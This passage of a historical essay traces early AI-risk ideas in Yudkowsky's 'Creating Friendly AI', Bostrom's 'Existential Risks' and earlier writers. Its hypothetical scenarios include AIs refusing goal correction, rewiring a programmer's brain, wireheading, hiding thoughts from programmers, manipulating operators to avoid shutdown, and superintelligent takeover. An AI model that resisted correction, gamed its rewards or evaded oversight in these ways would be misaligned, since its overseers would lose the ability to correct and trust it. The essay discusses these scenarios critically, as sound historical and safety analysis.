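| After two failures | 1% | −0.06 |

The AI tries twice and stops. It doesn't need pain or frustration to make it give up, because flashing is no longer connected to the noise and so has no value. If the programmers had made flashing a supergoal, the AI would have kept flashing forever.

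Some readers doubted that an AI would stay curious if curiosity were only a subgoal. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers should tell it in advance that curiosity is rarely useful but sometimes enormously so. If the AI is 98% sure that one attempt in a thousand leads to a great discovery, it would take 1,694 failures in a row to lower its confidence to 90%, and 6,086 to lower it to 10%. The programmers can therefore make the AI persistent without giving it a second supergoal that might compete with Friendliness.

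The same mechanism is supposed to protect the supergoal, since the AI judges any change to itself by its present goals. Yudkowsky explained why the AI would not simply change those goals: "Because a Friendly AI wouldn't want to modify the goal system." This was essentially Bostrom's argument, which Yudkowsky had rejected in their 1999 debate.

He also used this argument against *wireheading*, in which an AI pursues a signal of success instead of success itself. His example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that wrote its own rules of thumb and scored them. One rule earned almost the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of any valuable idea. Lenat stopped this by sealing off part of the code. Yudkowsky thought this would work only for a simple program, and that a more mature AI would recognise wireheading as a failure by its present goals. However,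 Eurisko's scoring system favoured a rule that happened to exploit it; Eurisko had not planned to cheat. A learning process can favour similar behaviour in an AI before the AI has any goal that would make it object.

### The programmers' statements as evidence

A well-ordered set of subgoals does not protect against a wrong supergoal. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to treat its supergoal as a best estimate of something outside itself, which the programmers had tried to describe, perhaps badly. He called this "external reference semantics". The AI would treat both what the programmers told it and the code they wrote as evidence about the right supergoal. If a programmer could not make the AI crave ice cream by telling it to, writing the craving into its code should not work either.

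He showed how an AI would weigh such evidence with the statement "curiosity leads to discoveries". The AI starts out 10% sure that this is true. It expects a programmer to say so 90% of the time if it is true, and only 0.01% of the time if it is false. When it hears the statement, the probability becomes:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.0001) ≈ 99.9%

One sentence from the programmers is enough to convince the AI, mainly because it thinks they would almost never say it by mistake. If it expected them to make that mistake 10% of the time, the sentence would raise the probability only to 50%.

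The programmers must therefore be honest. If they claim 99% certainty but are wrong one time in five, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 80%. Yudkowsky had advised programmers in 1998 never to lie to an AI, and he now had a calculation to support that advice.

Yudkowsky admitted that the method was partly circular, since the AI's belief in the programmers' reliability also comes from the programmers. He replied that the AI could test that belief. Testing works for curiosity, because the AI can see whether curiosity produces discoveries. It works less well for the supergoal, because the AI can test whether it predicts the programmers' approval correctly, but not whether they approve of the right things.

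### A goal that goes wrong, and the repair

Yudkowsky explored one failure in four short dialogues. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI takes this to mean that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

1. The AI has a fixed supergoal. The programmer protests that this is not what he meant, but the AI refuses to change its goal because that would lead to fewer copies.
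2. The programmer adds a higher goal, which the AI takes to be making him satisfied with its goal system. It decides to rewire his brain so that he will be satisfied with anything.
3. The AI understands that its goals are supposed to come from what a sane programmer wants, and that his later statements are probably better informed. It accepts the correction, but it has already transformed the American Midwest.
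4. The AI also knows that it has misunderstood goals before and that a mistake here would be terrible. It asks first.

The last step follows from ordinary expected values. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that the programmer wants copies. Making them would gain 100 points if the AI is right and lose a million if it is wrong. Asking loses 1 point.

- Acting at once is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −9,901.
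- Asking first is worth 0.99 × 100 − 1 = 98.

If an AI is completely certain of its goal, and acting at once scores 100 points while asking first scores 99, it will never ask. An AI that is uncertain of its goal has a reason to listen to people. This idea was an advance on the debate of 1999, when neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom had proposed an AI that would want people to correct its goals.

The AI's reason to ask disappears as it becomes sure of itself. Yudkowsky intended this, since he wanted a mature AI to correct its programmers' mistakes. But an AI that becomes confident in a wrong interpretation will stop asking when it most needs correction. The repair also requires the AI to recognise how bad a mistake would be. If it put the loss at 50 points instead of a million, acting at once would be worth 98.5 points and it would not ask.

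### Correcting the design itself

The programmers might also make a mistake in designing how the AI interprets what they tell it. Yudkowsky proposed two further layers to deal with this.

In "shaper/anchor semantics", the AI studies the principles people use to choose between moral beliefs, such as consistency and avoiding obvious bias. It can then notice when a goal conflicts with the principles its programmers say they follow. If a programmer is secretly ashamed of an instruction, the shame counts against the instruction.

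In "causal validity semantics", the AI examines what caused each part of its goal system. A line of code normally exists because a programmer had a purpose, and the AI can keep the purpose while replacing the code. Yudkowsky counted wireheading among the causes that give the AI no reason to keep the result, and a memory fault would presumably be another. He hoped that if a later researcher wrote a better book called "Creating Friendlier AI", based on a completely different philosophy, the AI would redesign itself to match.

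The AI needs some standard for deciding which causes are valid. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticized the institute's guidelines in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) for relying on the words "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. Yudkowsky had conceded in the book that some circularity might be unavoidable, because the goal system has to judge itself. He hoped that a small core of correct Friendliness would be enough for the AI to repair the rest. The programmers would then have less to get right, but an error in the core could still corrupt every later repair.

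Yudkowsky also proposed safeguards beyond self-correction. One was a rule that a young AI should never conceal its actions or thoughts from its programmers. He granted that concealment might be right if the programmers were about to make a terrible mistake, but argued that an AI that believes they are is more likely to have gone wrong itself. He expected a Friendly AI to agree, because it would see that it was new and untested and would have no pride to defend.

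A "flight recorder" would store every input with exact timing, so that people could later reconstruct the AI's mind as it was at any moment. An AI that had turned hostile would have to hide the thought "I shall now obscure my intentions" from every tool people might ever invent, not just those that already existed. The equipment would be very expensive, and checking the whole record would take as much computing power as the AI had used in its life. The cheaper alternative was a permanent, human-readable log of the AI's thoughts.

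### Regulation, openness and timing

Yudkowsky opposed both regulation and "relinquishment" (giving up dangerous research altogether), and favoured selective support instead. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) quotes him as expecting that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky also thought that the most advanced projects were already a force for Friendliness. Hibbard called this neglect of politics a fundamental error.

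Another chapter of the book gives a reason to side with Hibbard. Yudkowsky considered it unsafe to create AI by *directed evolution*, in which a computer varies many programs and keeps the best. He warned that projects using this method might have ten times the money and hardware of their rivals, and that this could make up for having less able researchers. In that case, the most advanced project would not be the one that best understood the danger.

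In the same chapter, Yudkowsky argued that it is better to solve Friendliness early, because as computers get faster, people need less understanding to build a dangerous AI. He estimated that with about 10²⁵ operations per second, simply breeding programs to play chess might produce a superintelligence, which would probably not be Friendly. In January 2000 he had wanted to hurry because of nanotechnology. Unfriendly AI was now a second reason to hurry, but only with the safety work, not with AI in general.

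He did not treat the design as a secret. The institute published the whole text and asked academics and futurists to comment.

### What Yudkowsky had changed since 1998

| Question | 1998–1999 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Will a superintelligence do what is right? | Very probably, if anything is right | Only if programmers design it to want to |
| Should programmers give it a final goal? | No | Yes, but one that it can correct |
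| Will it keep that goal? | No, whatever people do | Yes, apart from corrections |
| What comes first? | The Singularity | What individual people choose |
| How fast will it improve itself? | Possibly in a fraction of a second | Probably in weeks or hours |
| Should people force rules on it or lie to it? | No | No |
| Is there one correct morality? | He assumed so in order to act | He hoped that good reasoning would converge |

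The first four rows show views Yudkowsky reversed, and the last three show views he kept. He still rejected Asimov's Laws and still wanted programmers to explain their reasons to the AI, but he no longer thought these explanations could replace a goal.

The design in "Creating Friendly AI" is close to Bostrom's compromise of February 1999, in which an AI would start with respect for human rights but could later revise its motives. Yudkowsky added a reason for the AI to accept correction and a detailed account of how it would accept it.

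"Creating Friendly AI" kept some of Yudkowsky's earlier optimism. He wrote that if programmers chose to make an AI Friendly, the result should be "*the* Friendly AI", whichever team built it. He saw some chance of "unplanned Friendliness" even in an evolved superintelligence launched as a last resort while self-copying machines consumed the Earth. This fits his later statement that he did not finally give up his old view until late 2002.

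### Bostrom and other names in the book

Yudkowsky does not name Bostrom in the chapters on human motives, subgoals and self-modifying AI, even where he uses arguments that Bostrom had put to him. The word "singleton", which both men had used on the list in 1998, appears uncredited in a table of assumptions, where it just means a single AI rather than a population of them.

The reference list of "Creating Friendly AI" includes Bostrom's "Existential Risks" but dates it 2002, and version 1.0 came out in June 2001. Another entry has an access date of November 2012, so someone edited the list later. Yudkowsky may have cited an earlier draft of Bostrom's paper and an editor then updated the entry, or someone may have added the entry afterwards. The list alone is not good evidence that Yudkowsky cited Bostrom in 2001.

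The list has twenty entries, including two books by Drexler, Lenat's paper on Eurisko, several works on evolutionary psychology and six works of fiction. Nothing by Good or Vinge is on it, although one glossary entry uses "Power" in Vinge's sense and another describes Moravec's method of uploading. Yudkowsky based his list of frequent questions on what people had asked "on mailing lists over the years", but he did not name them there. In the glossary he repeats a suggestion for how to use "transhuman", "superintelligence" and "Power", but cannot recall who made it. He also offered to name anyone who proved or disproved a mathematical claim about his noise-making AI, but the passage names nobody. Drexler and Goertzel supplied praise for the opening page.

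### Later judgements, and goals that people can read

Yudkowsky later dismissed everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as obsolete, which includes this book. He had begun to replace parts of it well before then. He described *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) as an update to the part of the theory about what a Friendly AI should be trying to do. Hibbard thought the new version less ambiguous but still weak on politics. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a LessWrong discussion about ten years after the book came out, one reader asked whether such a dated text was still worth reading. Another said that it had led them to Yudkowsky's work and called the chapter on human motives particularly insightful.

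The main technical objection is that the design needs an AI whose goals people can write down and read back. The AI must keep Friendliness separate from its subgoals, assign probabilities to different versions of Friendliness, and know why each part of its code exists. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this objection. He warned that a labelled box in his diagrams might stand for a complex of memories rather than a single piece of data, and he planned for an AI whose thoughts people could not observe. He even considered neural networks that cannot understand themselves an easier case, because they could not rewrite their own goals. But such networks also could not inspect and repair their goals, as his method requires.

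As of 2026, the assumption has not come true. The leading models are neural networks, which are trained rather than written by hand. Developers can describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language and train a model on the description, but this does not install a supergoal from which the model derives everything else. Researchers can identify some of what happens inside a model, but cannot yet read out its goals and confirm that self-preservation, for example, is only a subgoal of helping people.

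Yudkowsky's distinction between acquisition and structure has lasted better, although he misjudged which would be harder. Today's models learn a lot about human morality from text, and can usually explain what someone would mean by asking an AI to love its parents, but nobody has a reliable way to give a model the goal of acting on that knowledge.

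## Bostrom's "Existential Risks", 2001–2002

In his earliest surviving post, from August 1996, Bostrom remarked that it would be interesting to list the ways intelligent life could destroy itself. Five years later he drew up such a list. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes 23 ways humanity could lose its future, including four entries reserved for something unforeseen. A badly programmed superintelligence ranks high on the list. For more about this risk, Bostrom referred readers to Yudkowsky, whom he had not cited in his 1997 papers.

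### From a talk to a journal article

Bostrom presented an early version in April 2001 at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto, then put a longer draft online. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, an undated notice on Foresight's website, he called the draft a "beefed-up version" of his talk, asked for comments, and wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper.

"Creating Friendly AI" helps to date Bostrom's draft. In the chapter on policy, Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's definition of an existential risk and writes that badly programmed superintelligence is "number four out of eleven" in Bostrom's list of sudden disasters. The surviving copy of the book dates Bostrom's paper 2002, but the chapter links to Bostrom's own website rather than the journal. Yudkowsky also uses the number again, remarking that many people would struggle to name two or three existential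 risks, "much less eleven". He therefore probably wrote the passage in 2001, and an editor changed the date later. If so, the draft was online by 15 June 2001, when version 1.0 of the book came out, and already listed AI fourth.

Bostrom's reference to Yudkowsky is probably a little older. He cited "Friendly AI 0.9", which Yudkowsky released on 18 April, and gave a web address inside "Coding a Transhuman AI". Yudkowsky separated the two texts on 18 May, so Bostrom most likely noted the reference between those dates. Each man seems to have read and cited an unfinished text by the other that spring.

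In the draft, Bostrom also recommended that governments spend more of their defence budgets on measures such as counter-terrorism, civil defence and stocks of antidotes. After 11 September he added a note saying that he had written this before the attacks, that American priorities had since moved in that direction, and that he wanted them to move further. Bostrom (2002) published the finished paper in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology* on 1 March 2002, while he was at Yale. The copy on his website is marked "First version: 2001" and gives his later affiliation, Oxford.

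### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A terminal risk kills its victims or permanently cripples them. An existential risk is one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ten years of a Nazi-style world empire would be horrible, but Bostrom counted it as endurable because humanity could recover. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities it hit, but not for humanity.

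Bostrom used "probability" to mean the best estimate that people can make with what they know. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but he still called the test the first man-made existential risk. By the same standard, superintelligence can be on the list without proof that it would be dangerous. This makes it easy to add entries, so the list is useful only with some idea of how likely each one is.

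Bostrom gave several reasons for treating existential risks separately. People have learned to cope with fires, epidemics and wars by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an error that ends humanity. Protection against such a disaster also benefits everyone, including people not yet born, so no company or country has enough reason to pay for it alone.

### AI among the bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

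Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, with names borrowed from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and from the title of a book on relativity by the philosopher John Earman. "Posthumans" are people, or their successors, who have gained far greater abilities and much longer lives through technology.

| Class | What happens | Entries | Where AI appears |
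|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a sudden disaster | 11 | Badly programmed superintelligence |
| Crunches | People survive but can never become posthuman | 5 | Only in a footnote |
| Shrieks | Posthumans arise but achieve only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | 4 | Flawed superintelligence; an upload that takes over; a regime that controls a superintelligence |
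| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | 3 | Evolution among uploads and AIs |

He ranked the bangs roughly by probability, though he offered the order as a basis for discussion. He put three dangers above superintelligence: the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down. Engineered viruses came fifth, and asteroids and runaway global warming came last.

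The entry on badly programmed superintelligence consists of three sentences and the reference to Yudkowsky. In this scenario, the builders mistakenly give the machine goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, and it is intelligent enough to succeed. In September 1996 Bostrom had assumed a malicious machine without explaining its malice, but here the builders' error is enough to cause the catastrophe without any malice.

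The entry doesn't quite fit its class, because a bang requires all intelligent life from Earth to die out, and a superintelligence that killed everyone would itself be intelligent life from Earth. The second half of Bostrom's general definition covers this case, since a world that contained only a machine with a pointless goal would have lost nearly all its potential. Yudkowsky's definition of failure in his plan of 2000 had the same gap, and no other part of it covered the case.

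In one of the shrieks, a flawed superintelligence takes over and carries out its faulty goals. In another, an upload improves its own mind, with each version better than the last at designing the next. If this happens suddenly, the upload could become superintelligent while everyone else stays at a human level, and then shape the world to suit itself. In a third scenario, a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. The machine may do exactly what the group wants and still be a disaster for everyone with different values. Yudkowsky was less worried about this, because he expected any team that made an AI Friendly to end up with much the same AI.

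In a footnote on crunches, Bostrom also considered a superintelligence that holds humanity back for ever. He doubted that this was a crunch, since such a machine would probably count as a form of posthumanity, which would make the outcome a shriek. In another footnote, he said it was extremely unlikely that robots of about human intelligence would exterminate people with conventional weapons, as depicted in films and newspapers.

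The main whimper scenario is slower, and Bostrom explained it in an appendix. Uploads and AIs can copy themselves almost instantly, so they could evolve much faster than people do. Some would spend part of their resources on things they enjoy but that don't help them compete. These "hobbyists" would fall behind, and they might die out unless someone enforced property rights across cosmic distances. The activities that survived might not involve consciousness. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but societies that didn't would then outcompete it.

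Bostrom concluded that the only way to avoid this outcome might be a singleton, which he now defined as an order with "only one independent agent" at the highest level. A singleton need not be uniform, and his examples included a democratic world government and a "friendly superintelligence". His conclusion depends on competitors being able to take what the hobbyists own. If defence is much easier than attack, hobbyists could keep everything they started with, even as their share of the universe shrank.

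He did not keep the four classes. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) offered what he called an improved scheme.

### The estimate of at least 25%

Bostrom described two ways to estimate humanity's chances of survival. The direct way is to give each disaster a probability, add up the probabilities and subtract the total from one. The indirect way relies on general facts about the world and needs fewer guesses about particular technologies.

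One such fact is the absence of any sign of other civilisations, the subject of Hanson's argument about the hard step. Bostrom thought several steps in life's past, such as the appearance of the first self-copying molecules or of complex cells, could be hard enough to explain this absence, so he could infer little about the future from it. Finding independent life on another planet, a case he had considered in 1996, would be bad news.

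He had also changed his mind about the Doomsday argument. In 1997 he was no longer sure what was wrong with it. He now thought it might be sound in theory, but that some of the conditions for applying it to humanity were not met.

Bostrom thought his own simulation argument, from a 2001 working paper, was more informative. He argued that people who don't believe they live in a simulation must accept either that humanity will almost certainly never become posthuman, or that almost no posthuman civilisation contains anyone who runs large numbers of simulations of people like their ancestors. Only the first would be an existential disaster, so the argument gives a reason for concern but not a figure for the risk.

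Bostrom also suspected that films and novels distort people's judgement. An audience enjoys watching heroes defeat an army of robots, but a film in which everyone suddenly dies would be dull. People may therefore overestimate how realistic the first scenario is and underestimate how realistic the second is.

He then gave his "subjective opinion" that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He did not calculate this figure, and he ranked the bangs without giving them individual probabilities. He also gave no date by which the disaster would have to happen. The 25% covers every risk on the list, not only AI. Bostrom added that even a 1% risk would deserve very serious attention, so a reader can reject his figure and still accept most of his recommendations.

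### Maxipok

One of Bostrom's recommendations was *Maxipok*, a rule of thumb for people who want to help humanity as a whole: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is best. He argued that because some risk of extinction always remains, following maximin would mean acting as though extinction were certain, so everyone should start partying.

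Maxipok does not distinguish between okay outcomes, so it ranks an 80% chance of a barely acceptable future above a 79% chance of a wonderful one. It is a reasonable rule of thumb while people can still reduce the risks substantially, because nearly everything else depends on avoiding disaster. It is a poor guide when two policies are almost equally safe, and Bostrom did not claim that it always held.

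The rule also does not call for avoiding new technology. Bostrom's definition counts a permanent failure to become posthuman as a disaster, so he concluded that without technology humanity would have no chance of an okay outcome. This conclusion follows from his definition, not from evidence about the world. Someone who would be happy for people to live much as they do now for another million years has less reason to accept the dangers of nanotechnology or superintelligence.

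### Why superintelligence should come early

Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, but possible to affect how soon it arrived. He proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, researchers should have vaccines before anyone has new biological weapons, and defences against self-copying machines before many groups can build such machines.

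He was prepared to go much further to control nanotechnology. If a country's refusal to join an effective system of regulation would probably lead to the end of humanity, he thought other states should be ready to use force against that country as a last resort. He did not propose anything similar for AI.

Bostrom wanted superintelligence early. He wrote that humanity would have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what", and that a superintelligence could advise on policy and reduce other risks. It would speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the period in which dangerous machines existed without adequate defences. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, although it would help people trying to reach superintelligence by uploading. Yudkowsky made nearly the same comparison in "Creating Friendly AI", and his plan of 2000 had already called for AI before nanotechnology.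 Bostrom did not cite anyone for the comparison.

The argument is sound if the danger from superintelligence stays the same whenever it arrives. Some invented figures show how much depends on this.

| Order | Risk from superintelligence | Risk from nanotechnology | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology first | 10% | 20% | 72% |
| Superintelligence first | 10% | 2% | 88% |
| Superintelligence first, built in a hurry | 30% | 2% | 69% |

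With these figures, coming first is an advantage only if haste does not raise the risk from superintelligence above about 27%. Bostrom did not discuss whether it would. He also did not apply his principle within AI research, where it would mean learning to choose a machine's goals before learning to make it superintelligent. Yudkowsky came closer in "Creating Friendly AI", because he wanted to speed up safety work in particular.

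Bostrom also considered the harm done by delay. About 150,000 people died every day, and many of them would have liked the chance to become posthuman. He wrote that if a good future has to include as many as possible of the people then alive, even a smooth transition eighty years later would be an existential disaster. He left open whether a good future has to include them. In December 1998 he had told Yudkowsky that waiting a year would be right if it dramatically improved everyone's chances of survival. At that death rate, about 55 million people would die in a year, or 0.9% of the world's population in 2001. Even if the aim is for as many living people as possible to reach a good future, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it raised their chance of surviving the transition by one percentage point.

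### What Bostrom cited from Yudkowsky

"Friendly AI 0.9" is number 35 of the paper's 104 references and the only one under Yudkowsky's name. Bostrom cited it twice. He first cited it after his example of a badly programmed superintelligence, as a source of "further analysis". He cited it again in the appendix, after the words "friendly superintelligence" in his examples of a singleton.

The second citation fits Yudkowsky's case for the Sysop, his superintelligent operating system for human space. Yudkowsky argued that if many superintelligences each ruled their own territory, an aggressive one would eventually appear and take over every territory it could break into. He compared this to turning over playing cards until the ace of spades comes up. Bostrom feared slow selection instead of a single aggressor, but both thought a world of many independent powers might not stay good for long.

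Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky's work for more than the first citation indicates. He used Yudkowsky's terms when he wrote that the builders might "mistakenly elevate a subgoal to the status of a supergoal". His example is also very close to one in "Creating Friendly AI", in which the AI's task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers.

| | "Creating Friendly AI" 1.0 | "Existential Risks" |
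|---|---|---|
| The task | Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Solve a mathematical problem |
| What the AI uses up | All the matter in the solar system | All the matter in the solar system |
| What it builds | "Computronium", matter turned into computing hardware | "A giant calculating device" |
| Who dies | Humanity | The person who asked |
| What went wrong | The AI looked too short a way ahead, or its makers turned a subgoal into a supergoal | Its makers turned a subgoal into a supergoal |

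Yudkowsky explained the mistake at greater length. People want a proof so that someone can read it, and they don't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. If programmers make the proof itself the supergoal, the AI never receives this context. Bostrom made much the same point with an example in which the AI kills the person who asked the question.

Bostrom cited version 0.9, but the wording in the table comes from version 1.0, two months later, so Yudkowsky may have revised the passage in between. Version 0.9 must still have discussed the problem in some form, since Bostrom referred readers to it for further analysis.

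Bostrom treated making the proof an AI's supergoal as a mistake that people might really make, but Yudkowsky thought that only "sheer gibbering stupidity" would lead anyone to do it. If the AI merely failed to look far enough ahead, Yudkowsky expected many smaller mistakes to warn the programmers first, and he thought that an AI intelligent enough to convert the solar system would notice that doing so was not Friendly. This is reassuring only if the AI already has the right supergoal, because an AI without it could notice the same thing and carry on.

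In 2002, however, Bostrom did not use the more general point in Yudkowsky's book that converting everything into computing material would serve almost any goal. The machine in his example is dangerous because someone confused two kinds of goal. He adopted the broader argument later. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom cite the Riemann hypothesis by name to illustrate how a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal would seek the resources that people depend on.

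### Did Marvin Minsky invent the example?

Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky claimed to have invented the example. Yudkowsky introduced it as a variant of one of the "most frequently asked" failures, and elsewhere in the book he attributed it to an imaginary sceptic. He had evidently heard something like it from other people.

According to *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, the idea "possibly originates" with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in a slightly different wording. Later retellings often leave out the "possibly". In the version they attribute to Minsky, a machine trying to solve the Riemann hypothesis takes over the resources of the Earth, but not the rest of the solar system, to build supercomputers.

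Minsky belonged to the Extropian list, so both men could have encountered the idea there. But neither named him in connection with it, and the later attributions don't establish when he first suggested it. Minsky may well be the source, but this is unproven. It is safer to say that Bostrom took his analysis of the example from Yudkowsky, who took the example itself from a discussion already under way.

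### Uncited texts and Brian Atkins

Bostrom did not cite Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity", "Coding a Transhuman AI" or "The Plan to Singularity". He cited Yudkowsky's comment on Vinge only indirectly, by listing the 1998 symposium under Hanson's name. The paper does not mention the 1998–1999 debate, although Yudkowsky warned about badly chosen goals in his posts there, which is relevant to the paper's entry on badly programmed superintelligence.

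Some of these omissions are easy to understand. Bostrom did not use the shrinking doublings from "Staring into the Singularity", and academic authors seldom cite mailing lists. It is more surprising that he did not cite I. J. Good. Bostrom's upload that designs ever better versions of itself is an intelligence explosion, though he did not use that term, and he gave no source for that step. He did now cite Vinge's 1993 article, which quotes Good at length.

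In the acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks 13 people by name for their comments, including Hanson but not Yudkowsky. One of the 13 is Brian Atkins, the Singularity Institute's co-founder and first funder, so at least one person from the institute read a version of the paper. Because Bostrom did not record what Atkins suggested, the acknowledgement is not evidence that the AI passages came from Atkins. Atkins could have shown Yudkowsky the draft, but Yudkowsky could also have found it through the public notice on Foresight's website.

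### John Leslie's book and what was new

The philosopher John Leslie's influence on Bostrom is easier to trace. Bostrom called Leslie's *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction* (1996) "excellent" and wrote that its first two chapters discuss some of the bangs in more detail. He took facts from it, such as the size of the world's plutonium stock and the number of past mass extinctions, and referred readers to it on the ethics of extinction and the Doomsday argument. Leslie also commented on the paper before publication.

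Leslie had made an estimate too. He thought humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries might be as high as 70%, which leaves a risk of at least 30%. Bostrom's figure is close to this but not directly comparable, because it covers any existential disaster, not only extinction, and has no time limit.

That difference is also Bostrom's main contribution. Leslie had written about human extinction, whereas in Bostrom's crunches, shrieks and whimpers someone survives and the disaster is a permanent loss of potential. His broader category could include machines that take over without killing everyone, and a superintelligence that faithfully serves a few people at everyone else's expense. For superintelligence itself, he cited Moravec, Vinge, Ray Kurzweil, the 1998 symposium and his own forecast, but not Leslie.

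## What both took from other people, and how later histories assign the credit

Bostrom named Leslie's book and said what he had taken from it, but neither he nor Yudkowsky named a source for most of the ideas they shared. Other people had already published nearly all of these ideas, but an earlier text influenced either man only if he came across its argument. A citation, reply or acknowledgement is good evidence that he did. A resemblance is much weaker evidence, especially on a mailing list where many members had read the same books.

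### Clemmensen's "Paths to the Singularity", April 1996

Dan Clemmensen was the closest forerunner on Yudkowsky's SL4 list. In January 2002 he told the list that his first essay on the Singularity was lost, but the Australian writer Damien Broderick had kept a copy and posted it the same day. Clemmensen (1996) dated the last update of *Paths to the Singularity* to 20 April 1996, almost four months before Bostrom's earliest known post and seven months before Yudkowsky announced "Staring into the Singularity".

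Clemmensen expected the Singularity to begin with something only "modestly more intelligent than the most intelligent human". He defined intelligence as technical creativity, so such an entity could improve itself. He called it the ">Web" and thought it would probably be a partnership, in which people set goals and made decisions while computers stored and processed information. It would grow in three phases:

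1. The >Web rewrites its own software until it makes the best possible use of every computer on the internet. This takes a few hours at most.
2. It buys control of suitable companies, orders automated machine tools and uses them to build more tools. A human-level mind would need between a few days and three weeks for this, but the >Web might need only hours.
3. It goes on to build machines that work with single atoms, or does something else that people can no longer predict.

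In September 1996, when Clemmensen told Bostrom that a self-improving machine would need weeks and not decades, he already had this timetable.

Clemmensen also wrote that the resulting entity, "S", could end all human life. In a separate example, S turns the Sun into a neutron star to get a faster computer. Clemmensen did not mention that this would kill everyone on Earth. He thought people should not worry about such outcomes, because S was inevitable and would destroy humanity only "after due consideration". He was more concerned about the first few weeks, when people might try to shut down the networks, or stop going to work at power stations once they realised their jobs had become pointless. Human partners with a racist or fascist agenda might also influence the >Web until it outgrew their ideas.

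He concluded that people should hurry, because delay is futile if S is going to be bad, and if S is going to be good, everyone who dies in the meantime misses the benefits. He argued that trying to design a good S is also futile, because another group will finish first or the design will make no difference.

The argument depends mostly on that last claim. If designers can influence what S wants, time spent learning how is not wasted. Even if they cannot, delaying a bad S still has some value, because everyone gets to live until it arrives.

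Yudkowsky took much the same position that November, but he traced his interest to Vinge and wanted to enhance human brains, not pair people with computers. The only idea he is documented as taking from Clemmensen is the self-optimising compiler, which "The Plan to Singularity" credits to Clemmensen.

On 6 May 1998 Clemmensen added that the first superintelligence could improve itself so quickly that it would probably take over the world before a second one existed. This is one way a "singleton" could come about. Clemmensen did not use that word in the passage, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky were using it on the list seven months later, without mentioning him.

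### Earlier statements in print

Many of the ideas are much older than the list. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, compiled a timeline of arguments about AI as a possible catastrophe, from 1863 to 1993. It begins with the English writer Samuel Butler, who feared that machines would replace people as the dominant beings on Earth and wanted all machines destroyed. The table compares six entries from the timeline, and three statements from outside it, with what Bostrom or Yudkowsky wrote later.

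| Idea | Earlier statement | Later statement | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine obeys a kind instruction with terrible results | Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", 1947 | Yudkowsky, December 1998 | None known, but Yudkowsky credited other science fiction with a related point |
| Superintelligent machines lead to a single world authority | Cade, 1966 | Both, December 1998 | None known |
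| A machine manipulates the people who could switch it off | Good, 1970 | Bostrom, September 1996 | None known |
| Build the machine first, then let it work out ethics | Good, 1982 | Yudkowsky, 1998 | None known |
| Ever shorter doublings once AIs design computers | Ray Solomonoff, 1985 | Yudkowsky, November 1996 | None known |
| AI is dangerous, but people need it against other dangers | Moravec, 1988 | Yudkowsky, 2000; Bostrom, 2002 | Both knew Moravec's work |
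| Superhuman machines escape confinement | Vinge, 1993 | Bostrom, September 1996 | Bostrom discussed Vinge's ideas in 1997 |
| Uploads arrive before AI | Hanson, 1994 | Bostrom, 2002 | Hanson commented on Bostrom's draft |
| People go to war over whether to build superior machines | De Garis, by August 1997 | Bostrom, December 1997 | Bostrom named him and cited his work |

Good's 1970 passage closely resembles Bostrom's 1996 warning. Good imagined a machine that recommends its own operators and picks older men who are not afraid of losing their jobs. It later replaces them with robots and has its opponents ridiculed, then imprisoned. He concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation". Bostrom's machine also gained power through suggestions that seemed reasonable. In 1998 Bostrom repeated Good's phrase about the last invention, but the phrase comes from a different article by Good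 and does not show that Bostrom knew the 1970 one.

In 1982 Good asked whether people had to solve the problems of philosophy before designing an ethical machine, or could instead build an extremely intelligent machine and ask it for the answers. Yudkowsky's interim goal system also relies on the hope that a machine could find the answers, but it is riskier because his AI would act on its conclusions without asking anyone. Bostrom's proposal in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) was closer to Good's. He suggested asking a superintelligence how people would judge a question if they could think about it for a very long time. But he wanted its builders to make it friendly first, since a machine with other goals might have no reason to answer honestly.

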